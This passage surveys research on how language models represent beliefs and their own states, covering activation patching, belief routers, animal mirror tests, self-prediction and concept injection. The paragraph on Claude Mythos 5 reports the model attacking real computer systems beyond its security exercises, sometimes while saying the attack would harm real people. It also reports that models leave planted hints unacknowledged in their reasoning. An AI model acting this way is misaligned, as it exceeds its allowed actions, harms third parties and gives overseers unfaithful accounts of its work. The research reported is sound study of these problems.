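Copying activations from one story into another gives a more precise test than pushing them in a general direction. A simple version would work like this:

1. Give the model the usual Sally-Anne story, ending with "Sally will look for the marble in the". It continues with "basket".
2. Give it the same story, except that Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble. It continues with "box".
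3. Run the first story again, but at one layer and one position in the text, replace the activations with those from the second run.
4. Let the model finish, and see whether "basket" has become "box".

If the answer changes, the copied activations affect the prediction. But they may carry nothing more than the word "box", which the model must have chosen by its last layers. It is better to copy from a story about something else, in which Tom watches Mia move a key from a drawer to a jar:

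| Answer about Sally after copying | What the copied activations probably carried |
|---|---|
| Basket | Nothing that affects this prediction |
| Jar | The finished answer to Tom's story |
| Box | Something more general, such as "the character saw the move" |

Even the answer "box" is ambiguous, because the marble really is in the box. The copy may have switched the model from Sally's view to the facts without changing the model's representation of her belief. A researcher would need to ask further questions, such as what Sally will say to Anne.

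*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the method's results also depend on which stories researchers choose, how much they copy at once and how they score the outcome. Copying only part of the activations may change the answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes. One safeguard is to remove the information from an ordinary run and check that the model then fails.

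### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, copied activations to work out how Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, answers questions about beliefs. In their stories, two people each fill a container. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To say what Carla believes is in the cup, the model appears to go through four steps:

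1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. Alongside each drink, it stores the marks of the person and the container that belong with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the mark of the matching drink, which is "second".
4. It looks back to the second drink and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a mark next to the stored information and another where it will use that information later, and matches the two copies to retrieve the information.

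To test this, they used a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the end of the question from this story into the original one. When they copied from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it had already retrieved the drink. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this answer, because the correct drink in the second story was the first one, and the first drink in the original story is beer. Memorised typical answers would not explain "beer", and neither would copying over the answer to the second story.

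Bob normally doesn't know what is in Carla's cup, so the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which he could not. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the activations for the sentence about seeing was enough to change the answer. After layer 31, copying those for the question was enough. In the layers between these ranges, they had to copy both, which would be expected if the model was matching a mark in one place with a mark in the other. Because each story had only two characters, they could not establish exactly what the model retrieves in this step.

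Most of this evidence concerns whether a character knows something rather than whether the character holds a mistaken belief, although Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in stories from the collection that includes Noor's story. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results do not explain its failures.

Marks for order seem to work well only in short texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". For facts in the middle of a list of 20, order accounted for only about a fifth of the answers of the model they examined most closely. The models compensated by also searching for the word in the question and using direct pointers to the answer. A model tracking the beliefs of many people would probably need these methods too. These findings change the account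 of how the model finds a stored item, but not the claim that it stores items together and retrieves them when a question requires it.

### One slot for the colour and a switch for the point of view

A model also has to keep what Anna believes apart from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where small open models do this. A typical text was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two sentences varied, so the model could not succeed by always repeating the last colour.

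Steele and colleagues trained a procedure to find a few combinations of activations that control the answer, instead of copying all the activations at one position. They found a "value slot" at the colour word, which holds the colour, and a "router" at the end of the question, which determines whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one.

The slot makes no distinction between belief and reality. Combinations that controlled answers about Anna's belief had nearly as much effect on answers about the real cup, and the reverse. The router does make the distinction. To show this, Steele and colleagues copied its activations from a text about somebody's belief concerning another object in another colour, say a green bowl. They copied them into the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which models normally complete with the real colour, red. If the copied activations had contained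 a colour, the model would have said "green". It said "blue", the colour that Anna believed the cup to be. The corresponding switch from belief to reality also worked every time:

| Model | Effect of the slot on the other kind of question | Effect of the router on its own kind | Largest effect of the router on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 100% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 100% | 0% |
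| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 100% | 1% |

The models also depend on the router in normal use, so it is not a dormant pathway. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2, correct answers about belief fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent, while removing random combinations had almost no effect.

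The study also shows why probes are not enough. In one model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot at that word did not use this difference to select an answer. Someone using only probes could easily have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

Steele and colleagues compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model had to infer from what Anna saw. In models without further training to follow instructions, the combinations that controlled one kind of belief had 74 to 97 per cent of their usual effect on the other. In one instruction-trained model, the figure in one direction was only 47 per cent. When the researchers changed which of two painters the observer had seen, at least 98 per cent of the inferred beliefs reversed, but the stated ones hardly ever changed.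 At least two kinds of cue therefore affect the same slot, so it cannot be just a record of what someone saw.

The colour in the slot and a router that selects Anna's point of view together represent her belief. The slot alone is not a variable for belief, because it also holds the real colour in the same way. Each text in the test of belief against reality had only one believer, so the experiment does not show that a router can separate Anna's beliefs from Ben's. The two-person stories of Prakash and colleagues come closer to showing this.

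Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, offer partly independent support from a study that an AI system planned and carried out. The system gave Pythia-1B, a very small model, text saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent, but left accuracy on the facts at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100 per cent. These results are consistent with separate mechanisms for belief and reality. But only the false location appears in the text, so a simpler explanation is also possible. The first head may just copy a place from the text, while the other three make the model more likely to answer from what it learned in training. Steele and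 colleagues avoided this problem by stating both colours.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In one Qwen model, the slot for ordinary beliefs controlled these nested answers at 90 per cent of its usual strength. In another, the nested question had its own router, which had no effect on questions about a single person's belief. Steele and colleagues regard both results as preliminary because each comes from one model. If they hold up, a model can use the same kind of storage for each further level of belief but needs a new way of selecting what to retrieve.

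Larger models, too, go wrong at selection. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many nested questions are easier than they look. If four people watch someone move a cake and all know that the others are watching, a single fact settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. Only 3 of 120 four-level questions in one published test depended on a different event at every level. On new questions that all met this condition, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5 per cent at the first level and 20 per cent at the fourth. With extended reasoning they reached 60.5 per cent at the fourth level, while twenty people who could not reread the stories scored 6.7 per cent.

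You and colleagues then tested two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by blocking their access to one paragraph of a story at a time while they answered. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled it typically cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. For these, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference, while hiding the one that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect. The models had retrieved a belief, but the wrong one. This fits a division between storing and selecting, although You and colleagues did not look for the router itself.

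### The same circuit for beliefs and paintings

If a painting shows the cup as green, a model has to keep that colour apart from the real one, just as it does with Anna's belief. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han tested whether it uses the same router for both. They trained a router on one kind of context and applied it to others, including beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random choice and 100 is the effect of a router trained on the context itself, the transferred routers averaged 71, 73 and 89 in three models, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

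If a model treats a belief exactly like a picture, one could take this as evidence that it lacks a theory of mind. Zaitchik used outdated photographs to check whether a child's difficulty was with minds in particular. By the same reasoning, the model may have no ability specific to minds, in which case its correct answers would show only that it can keep several descriptions of a cup separate.

The other answer is that this is how a theory of mind is built. Anything that represents false beliefs must be able to store a description without treating it as true, and it can use the same storage for paintings. People use ordinary memory to remember what Sally saw, and we still say they have theory of mind. A belief differs from a picture in how it changes and what it leads to. Unlike a painting of the cup, Anna's belief about the cup changes when she sees someone repaint it, and together with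 her desires it determines what she does.

The second answer seems right to this extent: sharing a circuit is no evidence against theory of mind unless the model also treats beliefs and pictures alike where they should differ. Four tests could show whether it does:

| Test | Result that favours mere storage of descriptions | Result that favours theory of mind built from shared parts |
|---|---|---|
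| Someone repaints the cup in front of Anna and next to a painting of it | The model updates both colours or neither | It updates only Anna's belief |
| A researcher changes where Anna thinks the cup is by altering activations | Only answers about what she thinks change | Predictions of what she will do and say change too |
| The same change, when Anna wants to avoid the cup | She still heads for the place she thinks it is | She now stays away from that place |
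| Anna and Ben have different false beliefs | Changing one belief also changes the other | Each belief changes separately |

The evidence so far is incomplete. Inferred beliefs do depend on what the observer saw, but Steele and colleagues did not check whether a painting would wrongly change in the same way. They also did not test predictions of action. The modest effects that Zhu and colleagues found are the most direct evidence on those. The three models in the companion study have only about three billion parameters each, and in the main study they could not reliably work out beliefs from what a character had seen. A mechanism specific to belief might therefore exist only in larger models.

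Another experiment in the companion paper raises a doubt about the second test. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. One change to the activations always altered the colour the model reported but never the recipient. Another always altered the recipient but altered the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less complete in a second model, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in about half the cases. If beliefs work the same way, a researcher could change a model's answer about what Sally thinks without changing its prediction of where she will look, and no single variable would be behind both answers.

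## Behavioural tests of self-knowledge in animals and machines

The top type of Hintze's ladder, self-awareness, covers at least five capacities, and the evidence suggests that an animal or machine can have one without the rest:

| Capacity | What the subject has to do | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Body model | Predict how its own body will move | Damage a robot and see whether it learns to walk again |
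| Self-recognition | Pick itself out from others | Mark an animal's face and show it a mirror |
| Knowing what one does not know | Act differently when it lacks information | Let the subject skip a question or ask for help |
| Self-prediction | Forecast its own behaviour | Ask a model what it would answer, then check |
| Introspection | Report an internal state because it is in that state | Add a concept to a model's activations and see whether it notices |

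Psychologists call the third capacity a form of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge or thinking.

### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. Its software had information about the robot's parts but not about how they fitted together, and it learned in rounds:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
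2. The software generated 15 candidate models of the body to explain the readings so far.
3. The software looked for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

The robot would learn nothing from a movement if every candidate model predicted the same tilt. After 16 rounds, the software used the best model to find a gait in simulation, and the robot then walked with that gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new gait.

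Later robots started with less information. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm learn a model of itself from about a thousand random movements. They then replaced one part with a deformed one, and the arm updated its model. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues surrounded an arm with five cameras, and the arm learned to predict which points in space its body would occupy. By 2025, Lipson's group needed only video from one ordinary camera.

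Like the delivery robot that tracks its own charge, these robots have a self-model but no theory of mind. Their models contain nothing about what the robot knows or wants, so we cannot learn from them whether a system could understand its own beliefs without understanding anyone else's.

Proprioception is the sense that tells us where our limbs are without looking. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, proposes a counterpart for language models, which have no bodies. Some language models send each fragment of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a reader cannot tell from the text which ones. Geiping trained several open models to name the expert that a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. Even a model with 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time, learned to do this with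 some accuracy.

The training also changed which experts the models used. The models mostly named the new experts, so they had not simply memorised the old answers. When two experts were almost tied, the models named one of the two but could not identify which had won. They had learned something about their own workings without extra practice at understanding other minds.

### Mirrors and marks

In 1970, Gordon Gallup left chimpanzees alone with a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened the reflection or called to it, as if it were a stranger. After about three days they were using it to pick food from their teeth and groom places they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke up, they hardly touched the marks until he brought the mirror back. They then touched the marks repeatedly, but monkeys given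 the same test did not.

Heyes objected in 1994 that animals may touch their faces more as they wake from an anaesthetic, with or without a mirror. Povinelli and colleagues answered her in 1997 by showing that chimpanzees touched the marked places more than the matching unmarked ones.

The biggest dispute is about the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues gave four of them a brown mark on the throat, where they could see it only in a mirror. Three scraped their throats on the sand or a rock, but not when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. Gallup and James Anderson replied that the mark looked like a parasite, so the fish might have been reacting to what they took to be a parasite on another fish. They also suspected that the injected dye irritated the skin.

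Kohda's group tested more fish in 2022 and found that brown marks led to scraping but blue and green ones did not. This fits both interpretations, because a fish that recognises itself may still scrape only at marks that look like parasites. In a 2023 study, six out of eight wrasses scraped their own throats after seeing a still photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat, but none did so after seeing a marked photograph of a familiar fish. A photograph does not move with the viewer, so the fish must have known something about what they looked like.

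Gallup argued that an animal that passes the mirror test has a concept of itself, and he inferred that it can probably understand other minds too. By that reasoning, cleaner wrasses, which have passed the test, should probably have theory of mind, but nobody has shown that they do. It is more plausible that the test requires less than Gallup thought. To pass, an animal has to connect an image with its own body, but it doesn't have to know that it has thoughts.

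Failure is also hard to interpret. In 2015, Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys with a laser spot that irritated the skin and that they could see in a mirror. Most later touched marks they could not feel, and some used the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies. They may have failed earlier because they lacked the right experience.

### Skipping hard questions

Rhesus monkeys do not recognise themselves in a mirror without training, but they can act on how well they remember something. Robert Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose between a memory test, with a peanut for the right answer, and a smaller but certain reward. On other trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had to take it. When Hampton showed no picture, they usually declined the test.

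Similar experiments began in 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues taught a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone, another for any lower tone, and a third to skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was close to the boundary, where it made the most mistakes, but it might have learned that these particular tones led to a penalty. In a later experiment with monkeys, Smith's group delayed and reordered the feedback so that the animals could not connect a penalty with any one stimulus, and the monkeys still skipped the hard trials.

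The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts these results but denies that they show metacognition. In his account, the animal has thoughts only about the world, such as "the tone is high", and holds them more or less strongly. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs 1 and skipping is worth 0.2. If an animal's belief has a chance p of being right, then answering is worth, on average,

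p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and skipping is better whenever p is below 0.6. The animal will skip the right trials if weak beliefs simply have less influence on what it does. It does not need the further thought "I am unsure".

This explanation resembles the behaviour-rule account of mind-reading and is just as hard to exclude. A 2007 study by Nate Kornell and colleagues makes it harder to defend. Monkeys that had learned to bet on their own visual judgments also bet sensibly, straight away, on a new kind of task that tested memory. The monkeys must therefore have some signal of confidence that works across tasks. Carruthers can still reply that using such a signal is different from having a thought about it. Software that passes a question to a human whenever a model's best answer has a probability below 60 per cent uses the model's uncertainty in the same way, and few people would say that the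 software has self-knowledge.

Carruthers also has a theory of how people know their own thoughts, which supports Hintze's order. Geiping summarises it as interpretation turned inward, meaning that we work out our own thoughts much as we work out other people's, from behaviour, circumstances and inner speech. If that is right, no one could understand their own beliefs without already having theory of mind. A test of this idea should measure both abilities in the same subjects with the same task.

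### A game of asking, telling and passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game that comes close to such a test. Four players, in two teams of two, watch objects go in and out of containers in a room. Players also leave and return, and they cannot see what happens to the objects while they are outside. The player being tested can ask someone what is in a container, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. At the end, one player has to name what is in a certain container, and a right answer earns a point.

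The right move depends on who knows what:

- **Own knowledge:** the subject has to answer. If it has left the room while others stayed, it should ask its teammate. If it was there to the end, it should pass.
- **Teammate's knowledge:** the teammate has to answer. If it missed a change, the subject should tell it. If it saw everything, the subject should pass.
- **True or false belief:** the teammate left early and has to answer. The subject should speak up only if the teammate's belief is now wrong.
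- **Friend or foe:** the subject should share information with its teammate but not with an opponent, though it may lie to an opponent.

Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios and gave each one ten times, with different objects and containers, to 28 models released since May 2024. A model that always chose the same plausible move would score 50 per cent. Ten people also played every scenario once and did well on all four tasks. They came from online groups about AI safety, so Ackerman uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear enough to solve.

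When models had to choose a move without first writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 failed all four tasks. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising when it might itself be missing something.

Perhaps the models understood their situation and had trouble only with the rules or the choice of move. To check this, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew what, and gave it to seven of the more capable models, again without reasoning traces:

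| Task | Score with the story | Score with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% |
| True or false belief | 64% | 97% |
| Friend or foe | 61% | 77% |

With the list, six of the seven models got every question about their own knowledge right. With the story, five of the seven scored exactly 50 per cent, the score a model would get by choosing to pass every time. The models' grasp of other minds was also less consistent than the headline result suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 per cent on the teammate's knowledge but 60 per cent on true and false beliefs. Models without a trace tended to tell their teammate things it already believed.

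In another control, Ackerman kept the story but asked one-word questions instead of requesting a move. Six models averaged 99.7 per cent when asked what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container. They averaged 95 per cent on whether the teammate knew the contents for certain, but only 61.5 per cent on whether they themselves did.

These answers also resolve an objection to the scoring. A player that asks its teammate and then answers correctly gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A player that passes gains q points on average, where q is the chance the object is still where the player last saw it. If q is above 0.5, passing has the higher average score, even for a player that knows it might be wrong. But a model that reasoned like this should have admitted it did not know for certain.

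With a reasoning trace, even older models did well at tracking what others knew, and the best recent ones reached human level on both kinds of knowledge. In one scenario, somebody puts an apple in a box and the subject leaves the room. Without a trace, GPT-5 chose to pass. With a trace, it asked its teammate, after reasoning that the players still in the room could have moved the apple. Models that referred to themselves as "I" in their traces tended to do better than those that used "you", though the traces of some that used "I" very often also repeatedly claimed knowledge.

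Without a reasoning trace, models can track what others know before they can track what they know themselves, which matches the ladder's order. With a trace, the best models can do both, so the gap depends on how a model has to respond. These results are the best evidence for Hintze's order in any of the AI experiments, and the task definitions do not guarantee them.

It leaves much open, partly because the two kinds of scenario differ in more than whose knowledge matters. The story describes the change that an ignorant teammate missed, but when the subject is ignorant, it describes no change, and the subject has to realise that there might have been one. Models may therefore have trouble with unseen possibilities rather than with judging their own knowledge in particular. Ackerman's list does not settle this, since it reminds the model that things can happen while it is out of the room.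 A fairer comparison would have both teammates leave early and ask the model whether the other one knows for certain what is in the box. If the model says yes, its difficulty is not limited to judging its own knowledge. Ackerman compares the result to the finding that children recognise their own partial ignorance only after about age five, but that finding does not separate the two explanations either.

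Across models without reasoning traces, scores on the other tasks generally rose and fell together, while self-knowledge scores correlated with none of them, nor with general ability or release date. This is weaker evidence than it seems of a dissociation, in which one ability is present or changes without another. If nearly all models score about 50 per cent on a task, their scores vary too little to show much correlation with anything. With reasoning traces, where scores varied more, self-knowledge stood out much less.

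Not every model shows the wide gap between self and others. Seven of the weakest models averaged 73.8 per cent on the one-word question about their own knowledge, which is better than the more capable group, and 78.6 per cent on the question about the teammate's false belief. The gap in the stronger models may be partly due to how companies train them.

### Predicting one's own answers

Predicting one's own behaviour is a different kind of self-knowledge from recognising that one lacks a fact. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be, without letting it reason in writing first. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

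They then trained models on such questions. To find out whether a model uses more than the examples it has seen, they also trained other models to predict it from its behaviour. These are the results on kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

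Each model did best at predicting itself. Greater ability cannot explain this, because the advantage goes in both directions. More examples would not have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had relied on a description of itself stored before this training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

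They suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict anything about long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a habit companies would like to know about. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

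### What an outsider could not find out

Binder's comparison between models tests for privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer could not get from the same inputs and outputs. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition that does not require it, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report.

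Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot do that, so the description probably imitates what human writers say about themselves. Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report about its sampling temperature as introspection, but not this description.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next piece of text. If the model gives two candidates the scores z₁ and z₂, the software picks the first with probability

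p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

When a model chooses between two words whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring word has a probability of 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1 and 73 per cent at 2. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and concluded that its temperature was high. The temperature affected Gemini's report by changing the sentence it wrote first.

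Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition counts a person as introspecting if they learn they have a fever by reading a thermometer that was used on them while they slept. For them, introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation. They also asked four models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures), at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

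Song and colleagues then compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with other models' judgments of the same text. The model that had written the text did no better than the others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes this to mean that an outsider can infer the temperature from the text, but none of the judgments was better than a guess. The result therefore counts against the example even under the lightweight definition, which requires accurate reports. The models showed no sign of using an advantage that a model could in principle have when judging its own temperature. It can compute how likely it was to choose each word, and a series of unlikely words suggests a high temperature.

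Whether self-prediction meets the stricter standard depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, and a model that has only seen examples of Llama's behaviour predicts it less well than Llama does. But anyone who can run Llama can give it the prompt and look at the second character of the response, which is far more accurate than asking Llama for a prediction and takes about as much computation. Self-prediction would clearly meet the standard only where predicting takes less computation than acting, for instance if a model could tell, without reasoning, what it would decide after reasoning at length.

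Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, include such a task in a set called Introspect-Bench, which tests models that have had no special training in self-prediction. The models do four things, all without written reasoning:

- predict one of the first ten words of their own response
- predict which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma if they could reason first
- work out which of five similar questions led to a response they had given
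- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of themselves

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But a model that was good at one task was not reliably good at the others. In the published scores of ten models, scores for predicting words correlated at about 0.56 with scores for predicting ethical choices. Scores for predicting ethical choices had almost no correlation (0.01) with scores for identifying the question. Ten models are too few for exact figures, but these results do not support the idea of a single ability to know oneself.

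The dilemmas come closest to meeting the criterion of Song and colleagues. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. A simpler explanation is that asking a model to predict its considered choice makes it consider the dilemma more carefully. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, they found that this request made it draw on more of the text, which they suggest led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A useful control would be to ask the model what a thoughtful person would choose. If those answers matched its later choices as well as its predictions did, the model would not have needed self-knowledge to make the predictions.

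### Inferring beliefs from conduct

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only a record of what a model wrote and did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. In July it had inferred from the models' reasoning traces that they appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but it now considers that claim too strong. During its attack, Claude Mythos 5 clearly treated 1 per cent of the evidence as a sign of the real internet and 72 per cent as part of the simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model piece by piece, they judged 79 per cent of it to be real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but this does not show that it secretly did so during the attack. Anthropic also edited the record and had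 the model continue from the edited version. At one point in the record, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went on acting outside the exercise about as often as before. A plain statement that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading its malicious software by the original route. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Neither a model's statements nor its actions are therefore enough to establish what it believed. The same conduct could come from a false belief, from indifference to whether the target was real, or from a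 habit of continuing what it had started. Unlike reading the original record, experiments that change the evidence and record both words and actions can make some of these explanations less likely.

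## Testing whether models can report their own internal states

Anthropic could only infer what Mythos 5 believed, even though it could edit what the model read. A researcher who directly changes a model's activations knows something about its internal state in advance, and can check whether the model's description of that state matches.

### Why a model's word is not enough

A model's description of its own thoughts may only imitate what people write about theirs, as Gemini's account of writing a poem probably did. Models also leave out real causes of their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answers in questions. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a similar weakness in people in 1977. Their participants confidently attributed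 their choices to factors that demonstrably had not caused them.

Even an accurate report may not depend on the state it describes. Geiping notes that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett drew attention to this problem in 2025 and called it causal bypassing.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

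| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a language model only because its developers trained it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description from inside, not through text the model has already written | A model rereads its last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
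| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as a state of its own before it reports it | A model begins "I am thinking about" and adds "love" only because a researcher has made that word more likely |

Gemini's judgment of its own temperature fails the internality criterion because Gemini based it on the sentence it had just written about elephants. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey tests it by asking a question that the injected word does not answer. A tendency to write "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought. He accepts that a correct "yes" is only indirect evidence.

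### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine Claude models with 50 words. For the word "bread", the procedure was as follows:

1. He asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before the reply. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector *v* that stands for bread.
2. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and that they would do so on some trials.
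3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he changed the activations *h* at one layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. Another model graded the answer. To succeed, it had to be coherent, claim detection, name the concept, and claim detection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would produce no false alarms in 100 trials only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower.

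The models said they detected an injected concept before they had written the word for it, so they could not have found the concept by reading their own answers. Opus 4.1 also did not say yes more often when Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the injections did not simply make it more likely to agree.

Most trials still failed. Opus 4.1 did not detect weak injections, while strong ones made the concept dominate its answer. With "dust", it described a faint speck of dust. With "ocean", it said it detected nothing, then wrote that the ocean remained calm, so the concept affected its answer even though it did not report it. Success was even rarer when Lindsey left out the explanation in step 2 and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers then suggested that it had recognised the concept.

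In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the bread vector into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not only on how odd the word looked. A fairly simple mechanism might produce this result, such as comparing the word with what the model had been about to write.

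### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in open models, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. Detection there has two stages:

1. In the layers just after the injection, a huge number of "evidence carriers" become more active. Each is a pattern in the activations that responds weakly to change in one direction.
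2. The evidence carriers suppress "gates" in later layers. The gates normally push the model towards answering no, so it can say yes once they are quiet.

To test this account, Macar and colleagues kept the injection but returned the gates to their normal activity. The detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They measured naming separately, by starting the model's answer for it ("Yes, I detect an injected thought") and letting it supply the concept. Returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Naming therefore depends mostly on other mechanisms, which Macar and colleagues place in later layers.

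A single direction that makes the model say yes cannot fully explain its reports of detecting injected concepts. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected both injections for 23 per cent of the pairs. If it said yes only when *w*·*v* was above some positive threshold, where *v* is the injected vector and *w* is the direction, it could never say yes to both, because reversing *v* reverses the sign of *w*·*v*.

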